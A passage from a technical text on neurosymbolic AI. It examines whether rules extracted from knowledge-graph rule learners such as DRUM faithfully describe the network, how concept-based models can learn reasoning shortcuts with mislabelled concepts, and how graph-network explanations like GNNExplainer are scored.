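A chain is easy to compute with matrices. Each relation gets an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every thing, with a 1 wherever the dataset contains the fact and a 0 elsewhere. Suppose alice has met bob and carol, and both have flu. To follow a contact arrow and then a diagnose arrow, we multiply the two matrices. The entry for alice and flu comes from alice's row in the first matrix and the flu column in the second:

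| | alice | bob | carol | flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alice's row in contact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| flu column in diagnose | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| product | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The products add up to 2, the number of routes from alice to flu. A Datalog rule only requires at least one route. Yang and colleagues describe an answer's score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply it, but their formula adds a rule's confidence once for every route.

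Neural LP learns how long its chains of relations should be and how much weight to give each relation at each step. To recover the rules, a program multiplies the weights along each chain. Tena Cucala and colleagues showed that the recovered rules can be unsound, meaning they derive facts the network doesn't predict, and incomplete, meaning they miss facts it does predict. They modified Neural LP so that the recovered rules always match its predictions, and on several benchmarks the modified version classified facts about as well as the original.

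Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, built a successor that usually predicts better. For each target predicate, such as diagnose, DRUM computes one matrix:

```
S = Σᵢ Πⱼ ( Σₖ a(i, j, k) Mₖ )

predict diagnose(x, y) if S(x, y) > β
```

The innermost sum blends the adjacency matrices Mₖ of all relations, using learned weights a between 0 and 1. DRUM makes one blend for each step j of the chain, up to a maximum length L, and multiplies the blends. It does this separately in N sub-models, numbered i, and adds up their results. It then compares each entry of the resulting matrix with the prediction threshold β.

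With δ relations there are 2δ + 1 matrices: one for each relation, one for each relation's inverse, and the identity matrix. The inverses let a chain follow a relation backwards. The identity matrix adds a step that stays at the same entity, so a short rule can be padded to the length of a longer chain.

The product of sums saves a great many weights. A benchmark with 237 relations has 475 matrices and therefore 225,625 two-step chains. Instead of a weight for each chain, a sub-model needs 475 for the first step and 475 for the second. But the saving has a price. Suppose a single sub-model has to learn that an uncle is either a parent's brother or an aunt's husband. It needs brother and husband at the first step, and parent and aunt at the second. Multiplied out, with the relation names standing for their matrices, this gives

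```
(brother + husband)(parent + aunt)
   = brother·parent + brother·aunt + husband·parent + husband·aunt
```

The two middle terms are unwanted because an aunt's brother may be the child's own father, and a parent's husband usually is. If all four weights are equal, the wrong rules get the same confidence as the right ones. Sadeghian and colleagues proved that a single sub-model cannot avoid this mixing, and that enough sub-models can represent any set of chains without it. Their proof does not guarantee that training will find weights that do so.

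They put DRUM and Neural LP in a "fully-interpretable category" because both make their predictions from rules alone, without learned vectors for individual entities. This seems plausible because every term in the expanded formula belongs to a readable chain. Wang and colleagues then examined whether the chains, printed as rules, make the same predictions as DRUM.

### A flu model that no plain rule describes

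DRUM's usual method gives each rule a confidence score by multiplying the weights along the chain within each sub-model and adding the results over the sub-models. If a rule shorter than L can fit into the chain in several ways, the largest value counts. The program then prints every rule that scores above an extraction threshold γ. The person who extracts the rules chooses γ, which has no effect on the network, whose predictions depend on β.

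Wang and colleagues consider a model with one sub-model, chains of length two and β = 1.5. For predicting diagnose, contact has a weight of 1 at the first step, diagnose has a weight of 1 at the second, and all other weights are 0. The rule "x has a disease if a contact of x has it" therefore scores 1 × 1 = 1. The entry for alice and flu in S is simply the number of her contacts who have flu:

| Contacts with flu | S(alice, flu) | Network predicts flu | Rule derives flu |
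|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 2 | yes | yes |

No value of γ gives a correct description of this model, even though it has only two non-zero weights. If γ is below 1, the program prints the rule, which is unsound, as the middle row shows. If γ is 1 or above, it prints nothing, so the prediction in the last row has no explanation.

Wang and colleagues proved two theorems about this. The first is that the extracted rules are always sound if γ ≥ β. DRUM's weights are never negative, so no fact in the data can lower a total. Each match of a rule's body adds at least the rule's score to the total. If that score is above β, one match is enough for the network to predict the fact. Wang and colleagues also gave a model for which every γ below β produces an unsound rule.

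The second theorem is that some DRUM models have no faithful Datalog program, however it is obtained. The flu model is one of them. Suppose it had a faithful program. On a dataset where alice has met bob and carol, who both have flu, the model predicts flu for alice, so the program must derive it. If carol is then replaced with bob throughout the dataset, the program must still derive flu for alice, because a Datalog rule cannot require two variables to stand for different things. (If the program mentions carol by name, another person can be used instead.) But alice now has only one contact, and the model does not predict flu for her, so the program is not faithful.

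Datalog fails here only because it cannot count. DRUM never withdraws a prediction when facts are added, so this obstacle differs from the one posed by a network that withdraws a prediction when it receives a negative test.

Trained DRUM models rely heavily on summation. Wang and colleagues trained models on 12 benchmark datasets, with four prediction thresholds for each, and extracted the rules with γ = β. The sound rules never covered more than 6.25% of a model's predictions, and in five of the 48 cases they covered none. The network reached all the other predictions by adding contributions that were each too small to produce the prediction alone. Every prediction does come from readable chains, as Sadeghian and colleagues said, but a list of those chains doesn't describe what the network predicts.

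### What a confidence score measures

This is harder to see because "confidence" has several meanings. In a neural theorem prover, it measures how closely the learned vectors match the predicates that replace them. In DRUM, it is a product of weights. Outside neural networks, it usually means the share of a rule's conclusions that the data confirm, as Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues (2024) explain in *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining*.

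One possible rule is that people speak the official language of the country where they were born. If the rule applies to ten people and the dataset confirms its conclusion for six of them, its standard confidence is 6/10. That may be too low, since the dataset may be missing some languages. AMIE, a program that searches for rules directly in the data, therefore also has a measure that leaves out anyone for whom the dataset lists no language. If there are three such people, the confidence rises to 6/7, or about 86%.

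Anyone with the dataset can recompute these figures, but they do not describe a network. A DRUM score of 0.9 does not mean that the rule is right 90% of the time or, in a model with β = 1.5, even that a single match of the rule produces a prediction. Human ratings of DRUM's rules, discussed later, concern whether the rules are true of the world.

### Rules that count

Wang and colleagues repaired the extraction by allowing rules to say that two things are different. The flu model then has a faithful description:

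```
diagnose(x, y) ← contact(x, z₁) ∧ diagnose(z₁, y)
               ∧ contact(x, z₂) ∧ diagnose(z₂, y) ∧ z₁ ≠ z₂
```

In words, alice has flu if at least two of her contacts have it. The repair assumes that different names stand for different things. If the dataset lists bob under two names, the rule counts him twice, but the network does too, so the rule still describes the network faithfully.

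There is a limit to the number of matches a rule needs. If each match of a body adds w to the total, then ⌊β/w⌋ + 1 matches are always enough for a prediction, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the flu model, this is ⌊1.5⌋ + 1 = 2 matches. If w were 0.1, it would be 16, and the rule would contain 32 conditions and 120 inequalities, one for each pair of contacts. A person could still understand the rule as "at least 16 contacts have the disease", but not from the printed formula.

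Different chains can also combine, for instance two contacts with flu and one suspicious symptom. To be complete, the program has to consider every combination of counts for every possible body. A family dataset with 12 relations and their inverses has 24 possible one-step bodies and 576 two-step ones. Even if no two-step body needed more than two matches, there would be more than 10²⁸⁰ combinations for each target predicate. The algorithm is correct, but nobody could run it to the end on such a model.

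Wang and colleagues therefore offer a cheaper version for a single dataset. For each prediction, it writes one rule listing the routes in the data that connect the two things. All these rules are sound on every dataset, and on the given dataset they account for every prediction. The extraction took less than three minutes on each benchmark. New data can lead to predictions that the rules do not cover, and then the user has to run it again. Wang and colleagues warn that the rules may be hard to interpret because they have so many conditions. (Rules with inequalities can also describe some graph neural networks faithfully, as *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) shows, but those belong with the other proofs about graph networks.)

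### Networks that cannot count

The other way out is to change the network. Wang and colleagues built two restricted versions of DRUM by replacing sums with maximums.

In SMDRUM, each sub-model contributes only its best matching chain, so ten matches of a chain count no more than one. The model then adds the sub-models' contributions together. Suppose β is 0.6, one sub-model gives 0.4 for a fever that indicates flu, and another gives 0.4 for a contact with flu. Neither reaches β alone, but together they give 0.8. This is the better medical rule from Alice's case, which required both the symptom and the contact. Plain Datalog can express this rule.

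MMDRUM also replaces the sum over sub-models with a maximum. Each prediction then depends on a single chain, so extracting every rule that scores above β, which failed for DRUM, gives a faithful set of rules. However, MMDRUM cannot represent the better rule. In the example, its maximum score is 0.4, so it predicts nothing. Lowering β to 0.3 would not help, because fever alone would then be enough for a diagnosis, and the model would diagnose alice with both flu and tuberculosis.

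The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are right with the share of true facts found. The scores for the first three benchmarks are averages over four versions of the dataset.

| | MMDRUM | SMDRUM | DRUM | Neural LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 (general facts) | 52.7 | 52.7 | 53.9 | 50.8 |
| NELL-995 (facts from the web) | 60.6 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 57.5 |
| WN18RR (word meanings) | 56.7 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 23.3 |
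| Family | 93.1 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

On the general facts, the restrictions lowered the score by about one point, and on the family data MMDRUM did better than DRUM. On word meanings, MMDRUM lost ten points, which is a substantial drop. Its low average on NELL-995 comes almost entirely from one of the four versions, where it found only 19% of the true facts. SMDRUM is usually more accurate than MMDRUM, but extracting all its rules takes exponential time, and on the family data Wang and colleagues stopped the extraction after a fixed period.

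Plain DRUM would be hard to justify on data like the family set for someone who has to explain predictions, because the readable version is also more accurate there.

A faithful rule can still be false, like the one that classed everything as a publication. Among the highest-scoring rules from MMDRUM on the family data is

```
sister(x, y) ← daughter(x, z) ∧ mother(z, y)
```

If Ann is Mary's daughter and Mary is Ann's mother, both conditions hold when x and y are both Ann, so the rule implies that Ann is her own sister. Because the extraction is faithful, we know without running the network that it makes the same prediction.

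### Newer rule learners

Many useful rules are not chains, including those that place several conditions on the same person. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) is a network that learns rules of almost any shape, including rules with branches and loops. It has a slot for each pair of variables, and each slot holds a weighted mixture of all the predicates. Messages passed between the variables narrow down what each one could stand for. GLIDR avoids most of the counting problem by taking minimums instead of adding up routes as DRUM does.

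The mixtures remain a problem. If a slot is 55% aunt and 45% uncle, the network uses both, and a printed rule has to choose one or join them with "or". Johnson and colleagues tried several ways of choosing and found that none worked best for all rules. One method, which keeps the heaviest predicates in each slot, produced this rule:

```
niece(x, y) ← niece(x, z) ∧ (aunt(y, x) ∨ uncle(y, x)) ∧ brother(y, z)
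```

The symbol ∨ means "or". The last condition requires y to be somebody's brother, so the rule can never apply to an aunt, although it mentions aunts. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a compromise in the weights between a rule for aunts and a rule for uncles.

The extracted rules were less accurate than the network. On the family data, the network ranked the correct answer first for 93.2% of the test questions, and the rules did so for 68.4%. On a medical dataset, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 71.2%. These scores measure accuracy rather than fidelity, but they imply that the network and its rules put different answers first on at least 24% of the family questions. Some of these differences may be due to ties, since hard rules often give several answers the same score.

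Even when every weight is exactly 0 or 1, GLIDR's result can differ from its rule's if the rule contains a loop. Suppose part of a rule's body requires three of x's contacts to have lent money in a ring, each to the next and the last to the first. If x's contacts include a ring of six lenders but no ring of three, each of the six has still lent to one contact and borrowed from another. GLIDR checks the conditions link by link, so it counts this part of the body as satisfied. Johnson and colleagues show that the checking is exact for rules without loops.

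*Neural Structural Reasoner*, by Jia, Pan and Ji (2026), goes further and names every part of the network. It has a neuron for each thing, each relation and each pairing of the two, so a user can follow an answer as a sequence of named activations. Jia and colleagues say that "the activation trajectory is the computation". When asked for a country that has an embassy relation with Brazil, the network first activated a relation about voting in the United Nations, which it had learned to associate with embassies, and then followed that relation from Brazil to the United Kingdom. A user can see that the answer rests on a correlation between votes and embassies, and can decide how much to trust it.

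A trace of one route may not be the whole reason for an answer. The network scores each candidate by either the maximum or the sum over all routes that reach it, treating different matches of the same chain as separate routes. With the maximum and a fixed cut-off, a list of the high-scoring routes should describe the network's predictions much as it does for MMDRUM. With the sum, the network can count, so the flu example applies again. Jia and colleagues choose between the two only by which scores better on validation data, although the choice determines whether plain rules can describe the network.

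They describe its accuracy as competitive, and their figures also allow a comparison with AMIE, a model made only of rules, with no neural network to explain. The measure is mean reciprocal rank, an average in which a correct answer scores 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if ranked second, and so on.

| | Neural Structural Reasoner | AMIE | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
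| Kinship | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

The program that searches for rules did better than the network with readable neurons on the two small datasets, but the network did better on the two large ones. Methods whose reasoning nobody can read directly scored highest on the large datasets.

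## Networks that reason over named concepts, and whether the names fit

Rule learners such as DRUM start from facts that somebody has already written down, but a camera supplies only images. Before a car can apply the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", a neural network has to detect whether the image contains either one. Many systems therefore use a network to assign named concepts to the input, such as pedestrian or red light, and then draw the conclusion in a second step that people can read.

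A person can check the reasoning over named concepts by hand, but the network still computes those concepts from hidden vectors, so the reader has to trust that its "pedestrian" means a pedestrian. In several standard tests, such a name means something else, even though nearly all the network's answers are right.

### Adding digits that nobody labelled

DeepProbLog (2018) combines neural networks with a probabilistic version of Prolog. In its best-known task, the input is two images of handwritten digits and the output is their sum. The training data labels each pair of images only with the sum, such as 8 for a 3 and a 5, and doesn't label the individual images. The user supplies the rule of addition, and the network must learn to recognize the digits.

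Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the calculation. The network gives each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that produce a given sum:

```
P(sum = s) = Σ P(first = a) · P(second = b)     over all a, b with a + b = s
```

Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.9 probability of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the second a 0.8 probability of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 0. The pair 3 and 5 then has probability 0.72, and the pair 8 and 0 has 0.02. Both pairs add up to 8, so the probability that the sum is 8 is 0.74. Any sum that no pair can produce has a probability of exactly zero.

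A reader can easily check the result by confirming that 3 + 5 = 8 and then looking at the images. But training only raises the probability of the correct sum, so it can reward "8 and 0" as well as "3 and 5".

### Whose parent is a citizen?

A concept bottleneck model has a similar layout, but its training data usually includes labels for the concepts. It might first predict whether an object is red and round, then use only those two predictions to classify it as a tomato. Ordinary concept bottleneck models process one object at a time, so they can't represent a concept like "parent of", which relates two. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) extends the design to several objects at once.

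Their example is Bart Simpson's citizenship. The user supplies a template saying that whether v is a US citizen may depend on whether some u is a US citizen and whether u is a parent of v. The model then tries everyone as u. If "and" takes the lower of two values, some made-up scores for Bart might be:

| u | US citizen(u) | parent(u, bart) | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willie | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Homer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
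| Bart | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The model keeps the highest value, 0.8, which comes from Homer. Taking the maximum corresponds to "there exists", so the explanation can say that Bart is a citizen because he has a parent who is one. Taking the maximum also avoids DRUM's counting problem, since two parents who are citizens count no more than one.

The most readable version, R-DCR, builds a logical rule for each prediction. On pictures of rock-paper-scissors hands it scored 98.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while ordinary concept bottleneck models scored between 53 and 64. On two citation datasets and a medical one, it beat or came within 1.5 points of a relational network whose reasoning is unreadable. With five labelled examples for each predicate, it still scored 98.1 on rock-paper-scissors and 90.6 on pictures of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with stacked disks.

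Barbiero and colleagues also tested whether the answers depend on the concepts. They added enough noise to the images to make about half of the concept predictions wrong, and R-DCR's performance fell to near chance on both tasks. When they corrected the concepts and the rules, R-DCR got everything right.

R-DCR uses hidden vectors to choose a rule for each case, so a person can check how the model applied a rule but not why it chose that one. Under one published rule for the Tower of Hanoi, a disk v is well placed if, among other things, u₁ is on top of u₂, u₂ is on top of u₁, v is larger than u₂, and u₂ is larger than v. No stack of disks can meet these conditions, so if the rule ever applies, the network must have assigned some of those relations wrongly. The model's score of 99.99 on the task does not reveal such errors.

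### Rules that only do the wiring

Marra, Diligenti and Giannini (2025), in *Relational reasoning networks*, keep the user's rules but move the reasoning into hidden vectors. Take the rule that a smoker's friends smoke:

```
smokes(y) ← smokes(x) ∧ friends(x, y)
```

For three people there are 12 possible facts and nine ways to fill in x and y. The network has a hidden vector for each of the 12 facts and each of the nine filled-in rules. Each filled-in rule receives the vectors of the facts it mentions, passes them through a perceptron, and sends updates back. The rule therefore determines which facts can influence one another, but the network learns how. A network with the same diagram could learn that friends of smokers avoid smoking.

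This freedom helps when a rule is only partly true, because the network can learn where it holds. On the hardest of three tasks about which continent a country belongs to, the network scored 0.48 without reasoning layers and 0.95 with three. On a kinship dataset, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for ComplEx, which scores facts from vectors alone, but training took about three times as long. On the large FB15k-237 dataset, the network beat the best rule-based competitor by only 0.003.

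The user loses the readable step. The network can also output a judgement on whether each filled-in rule holds, and 82% of these judgements were right on a dataset of paper citations. For the kinship data, there was no rule to read because Marra and colleagues connected all 25 predicates for each pair of people. They note that other methods could extract rules afterwards, but they did not try this.

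### Triples from a vision-language model

The designs described so far need a fixed list of concepts. In *Relational Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2026), a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, chooses its own concepts. Given a picture and a question, the model writes up to five triples of subject, predicate and object, each with an importance score. For a question about what food is on the plate near the fork, the triples include (pancake, is located near, fork), with a score of 0.95.

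Without the picture, the same model then predicts the next word of the answer once for each triple, from only that triple, the question and the answer so far. The system multiplies these predictions together, giving more weight to triples with higher scores, so a word ranks high only if most of the triples support it.

Swapping the triples tested this link. With its own triples, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 55.0% of the questions in GQA, a benchmark about everyday pictures. It scored 12.4% with triples taken at random from other questions and 59.3% with triples from the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning and could still see the picture, random reasoning lowered its score only from 52.0% to 26.1%, so the triples clearly affect the answer more than ordinary reasoning does.

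The triples have less to do with how the model found the answer. The model generates them from both the picture and the question, so it can arrive at "pancake" first and then write a triple containing the word. The importance scores are also easy to misread. The three triples published for this question score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, which the system's formula turns into weights of 35%, 33% and 32%. Even a triple that scores 0 gets more than a third of the weight of one that scores 1.

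Accuracy falls when the picture is withheld. Qwen scored 60.7% on GQA when answering directly, and another model, Gemma 3, fell from 44.2% to 17.4%. GPT-5-mini, rather than people, judged whether the triples were true of the pictures, and it gave Qwen's GQA triples 3.5 out of 5 for accuracy. Because the triples are in ordinary words, a user can check them against the picture.

### Right answers from the wrong symbols

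Consider a simpler system that receives images of two bits and outputs their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The rule is correct, and the training data labels only the output. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True bits | Network reads | Correct XOR | System's XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
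| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system gives the correct answer for every possible input. Its explanation for the second row, "1, because the bits are 1 and 0", is logically valid but wrong about both images. More data labelled in the same way cannot reveal the error, because the table already covers every case.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave the first systematic account of such *reasoning shortcuts*. Write g for the true concepts, α(g) for the concepts that the network reads, and β for the rule that turns concepts into an answer. For a network that gives each input one definite reading, a shortcut is a reading α such that

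```
α(g) ≠ g          for some g
β(α(g)) = β(g)    for every g in the training data
```

In the example, α flips both bits and β is XOR.

The same thing can happen in traffic. If a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights, a network that labels pedestrians as red lights stops whenever it should. The trouble starts when someone reuses its concepts. An ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency, and with this network it would also drive on when there are people in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" would not help, because the proof concerns the network's symbol. (Subgraphs extracted from a trained graph network can be badly grounded too.)

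### Counting the shortcuts

With this definition, one can count shortcuts before training. The count is the number of readings that produce every training label, minus one for the correct reading. It assumes that each image has definite concepts and that these concepts determine the answer.

For XOR, suppose the network reads both bits together and can read each pair as any of the four pairs. There are 4⁴ = 256 such readings. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have an XOR of 0, so the network can read each as either one without changing the answer. The same is true of (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both have an XOR of 1. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 readings that always give the right answer, of which 15 are shortcuts. If a single network instead reads the bits one at a time, it can only read them correctly, flip them, or always give the same value. A constant value makes the XOR always 0, so flipping is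 the only shortcut.

The difference is far larger for the addition of two digits. Ten pairs add up to 9, and each could be read as any of the ten without changing the sum, which already allows 10¹⁰ readings. Multiplying over all the sums from 0 to 18 gives more than 10⁷⁸. But if one network reads each digit separately and the data contains every pair, there are no shortcuts, because pairs of equal digits rule them out. Two images of a 4 must add up to 8, and the network reads them alike, so it must read each as 4. This argument fails for XOR because 0, 0 and 1, 1 have the same answer.

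Experimental results are consistent with the count. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on all pairs of digits, and 96.7% of the networks that read both images together learned a shortcut, compared with none of those that read the images separately.

The shortcuts return when the training data is incomplete. If the training set has only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. There are 60 readings of these four digits that give the correct sums. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, because 5 + 5 = 10 determines the value of 5 and the other sums then determine the remaining digits.

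In a larger test of the same kind, the training data had 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. One network trained with the Semantic Loss, a penalty for outputs that violate the rule, had an F1 score of 99.3% for the sums and 0.2% for the digits.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries. In the small example, nothing connects the 4 and 5 with the 3 and 2, so a network can swap the digits within either pair. XOR has a different symmetry, flipping both bits. It is addition in which 2 counts as 0, so adding 1 to both bits leaves the result unchanged. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, this approach also yields a program that checks whether the correct reading is the only one that fits.

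For tasks too large for counting by hand, the same overview recommends rsbench, a benchmark library from 2024. Its counting tool turns the conditions on α into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has, assuming the network reads the concepts separately. The library's tasks come with the true concepts, so researchers can score a trained network's concepts as well as its answers.

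One of these scores is collapse, the share of concept combinations that the network never outputs. A network that maps (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 0), and the other two pairs to (0, 1), uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. The network that flips every bit uses all four, so its collapse is 0, the same as a perfect network's. Telling those two apart also requires a table of true against predicted concepts.

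### What the remedies cost

Labeling the concepts is the obvious remedy. Marconato and colleagues tried this on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. They also tried an entropy term, which needs no labels and pushes the network toward using all concept values about equally often. The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores.

| | Actions | Concepts |
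|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Labels improved the concepts by 21 points but made the actions three points worse. Anyone who looked only at the actions would have picked a version with worse concepts. Even with labels, the concepts were far from reliable, partly because many of the labels needed for left turns were wrong. Even correct labels could not fully guarantee the concepts in a network that reads the whole scene at once. Such a network can be right on the labelled combinations of concepts and wrong on the rest, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations.

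On the even and odd digits, concept labels alone left DeepProbLog's digit score at 0.1%. Adding the entropy term raised it to 88.0%, and also requiring the network to reconstruct the image from what it had extracted raised it to 96.2%. Reconstruction discourages a network from giving two different digits the same name, but the network can still swap their names.

Training on several tasks that share concepts can work better. On a small set of digit pairs, DeepProbLog's digit score was 0.0% when it learned only sums and 37.6% when it learned only products. Learning both raised it to 99.8%. The price is a label for every extra task, and the tasks have to be well chosen, as the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 shows:

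| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that the sum and product leave only the correct reading here. That is a slip, because neither operation depends on order, so a network can still exchange 4 with 5, or 3 with 2. The comparison rules out these exchanges.

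Some recent methods use very few concept labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that reconstruction and entropy terms fail on the harder rsbench tasks. It instead ties each concept to a few labelled examples, and the network compares a new input with the average hidden vector of those examples. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single example per concept. So few labels might be enough because, when a network reads each bit separately, only two readings fit the XOR data, and one labelled image of a 0 decides between them. This relies on the network giving images of the same concept similar hidden vectors, which is easier for digits than for pedestrians. In the 2025 overview's comparison, neither full concept labels nor labelled prototypes removed all shortcuts from the driving data.

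In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) connect the network to the logic differently, matching each network output to one logical statement. On variants of the digit tasks, this produced significantly fewer shortcuts than passing on soft probabilities.

If shortcuts remain, the system can at least show which concepts are doubtful. A method called bears trains five to ten networks on the same task and rewards them for predicting different concepts from the same input. In the driving example, one network may label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Both still stop the car, but their averaged predictions have low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights.

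A single DeepProbLog network usually cannot represent such doubt. Suppose the true bits are 1 and 0. To reflect uncertainty about whether it has flipped them, the network should give half its probability to (1, 0) and half to (0, 1), which both have an XOR of 1. But it predicts each bit independently, so it can only give each bit a one-half probability of being 1. All four pairs then get a quarter, and the probability of the correct answer drops to 50%. NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids this with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, and its uncertainty estimates were at least as reliable as those from bears.

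These methods don't correct errors by themselves, but they reduce the number of labels needed to do so. Marconato and colleagues report that fixing shortcuts takes fewer labels when people label the concepts with the least confident predictions from the bears method, rather than from a standard network, because a standard network's confidence tends to be high even when its concepts are wrong.

### Testing what a concept means

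A user who receives a trained system can run a similar check without retraining it, provided that its concept outputs are visible. For the driving network, it could go like this:

1. Write down what "pedestrian" should cover, and list the concepts that lead to the same action. Here that is "red light". These are the likeliest confusions, because training had no reason to separate them.
2. Collect pictures in which the two come apart: pedestrians without a red light, red lights without pedestrians, both, and neither. Include combinations that were rare in the training data. A person has to label these pictures by looking at them.
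3. Run the network and record its concepts, ignoring the action.
4. Make a table with the true concepts as rows and the network's concepts as columns, and look for entries off the diagonal.

A few pictures are enough to show that a network has completely swapped the names of its concepts, but rarer errors take more pictures to find. If the network misreads one pedestrian in ten, a random sample of 30 pictures with pedestrians will still show no errors about 4% of the time.

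The pattern of errors determines what the user can do next. If the table shows that the network consistently swaps concepts, as with the flipped bits, renaming them repairs the explanation. If the network gives pedestrians and red lights the same output, it needs retraining to distinguish them. Otherwise, the concept could be accurately renamed "pedestrian or red light" or left unnamed, though leaving it unnamed raises the separate problem of how readers interpret unnamed predicates.

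A user who has no labelled pictures can train several networks on the same task and compare their concepts. If accurate networks disagree, the task's answers do not determine what the concepts mean. Agreement is weaker evidence that the names fit, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

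## Explaining a trained graph network with subgraphs and fitted formulas

The designs covered so far require choosing the network before training it. A chemist might instead receive a trained graph neural network that predicts whether molecules cause mutations. This network has no named concepts to inspect, only hidden vectors. The chemist can still run it on molecules, including altered ones, and build an explanation from its predictions.

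A post hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after training. For graph networks, it is usually either a subgraph, which is a small part of the input that accounts for one prediction, or a logical formula fitted to the network's predictions on many graphs. Both often score well, but the score is sometimes measured on something other than the explanation the reader receives.

### Learning which edges to keep

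*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the most widely used methods for finding subgraphs. In a two-layer network, only what lies within two steps of a node can affect the prediction for it. The method searches that neighbourhood for a small part that is enough to produce the prediction.

Trying every possible part would take too long, because each additional edge doubles their number. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, called a mask, and uses it to weaken the edge. It then adjusts the masks by gradient descent, leaving the network itself unchanged:

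```
minimise   −log P(y | graph with masked edges)  +  penalties
```

Here y is the network's original prediction. The first term is small if the network still predicts y from the masked graph. One penalty grows with the sum of the masks, so the masks of edges that contribute nothing shrink towards 0. Another penalty pushes each mask towards 0 or 1. At the end, the method drops the edges with low masks. It can also learn a similar mask for node features.

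Ying and colleagues derive this from mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y | subgraph), where H measures the uncertainty about the network's answer. H(Y) is fixed for a trained network, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the least uncertainty. To move from whole subgraphs to fractional masks, they assume that the network is a convex function, which neural networks are not. They report that the method often finds good explanations anyway.

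Take alice's record again, and suppose a network gives flu a probability of 0.88 on the whole record, and 0.12 if either the facts about her fever or the facts about bob are missing. With a penalty of 0.05 per edge, three of the possible masks cost:

| Edges kept | P(flu) | −log P | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| All but fever–tuberculosis | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
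| Only alice–fever and fever–flu | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.10 | 2.22 |

The second mask scores best, so the user receives four facts: alice has a fever, fever indicates flu, alice has met bob, and bob has flu. These facts fit both the better medical rule from the first section and its variant in which the contact can have any disease, so the user still has to guess the rule.

On real molecules, GNNExplainer picked out carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already associated with mutations.

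### Keeping or removing the subgraph

There are two obvious ways to test such a subgraph. One can run the network on the subgraph alone and see whether the prediction survives, or remove the subgraph and see whether the prediction disappears. *ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (2023), which proposes another method for finding subgraphs, uses the customary names for the two scores:

```
Fidelity− = P(y | whole graph) − P(y | subgraph alone)            lower is better
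Fidelity+ = P(y | whole graph) − P(y | graph without subgraph)    higher is better
```

A low Fidelity− means that the subgraph is sufficient for the prediction, and a high Fidelity+ means that it is necessary. Neither score measures how often an explanation and the network agree, which is what "fidelity" meant earlier.

Sufficiency is of little use without a limit on the explanation's size. As *BAGEL* (2022) points out, the full input is also a faithful explanation, and it would get a perfect Fidelity−.

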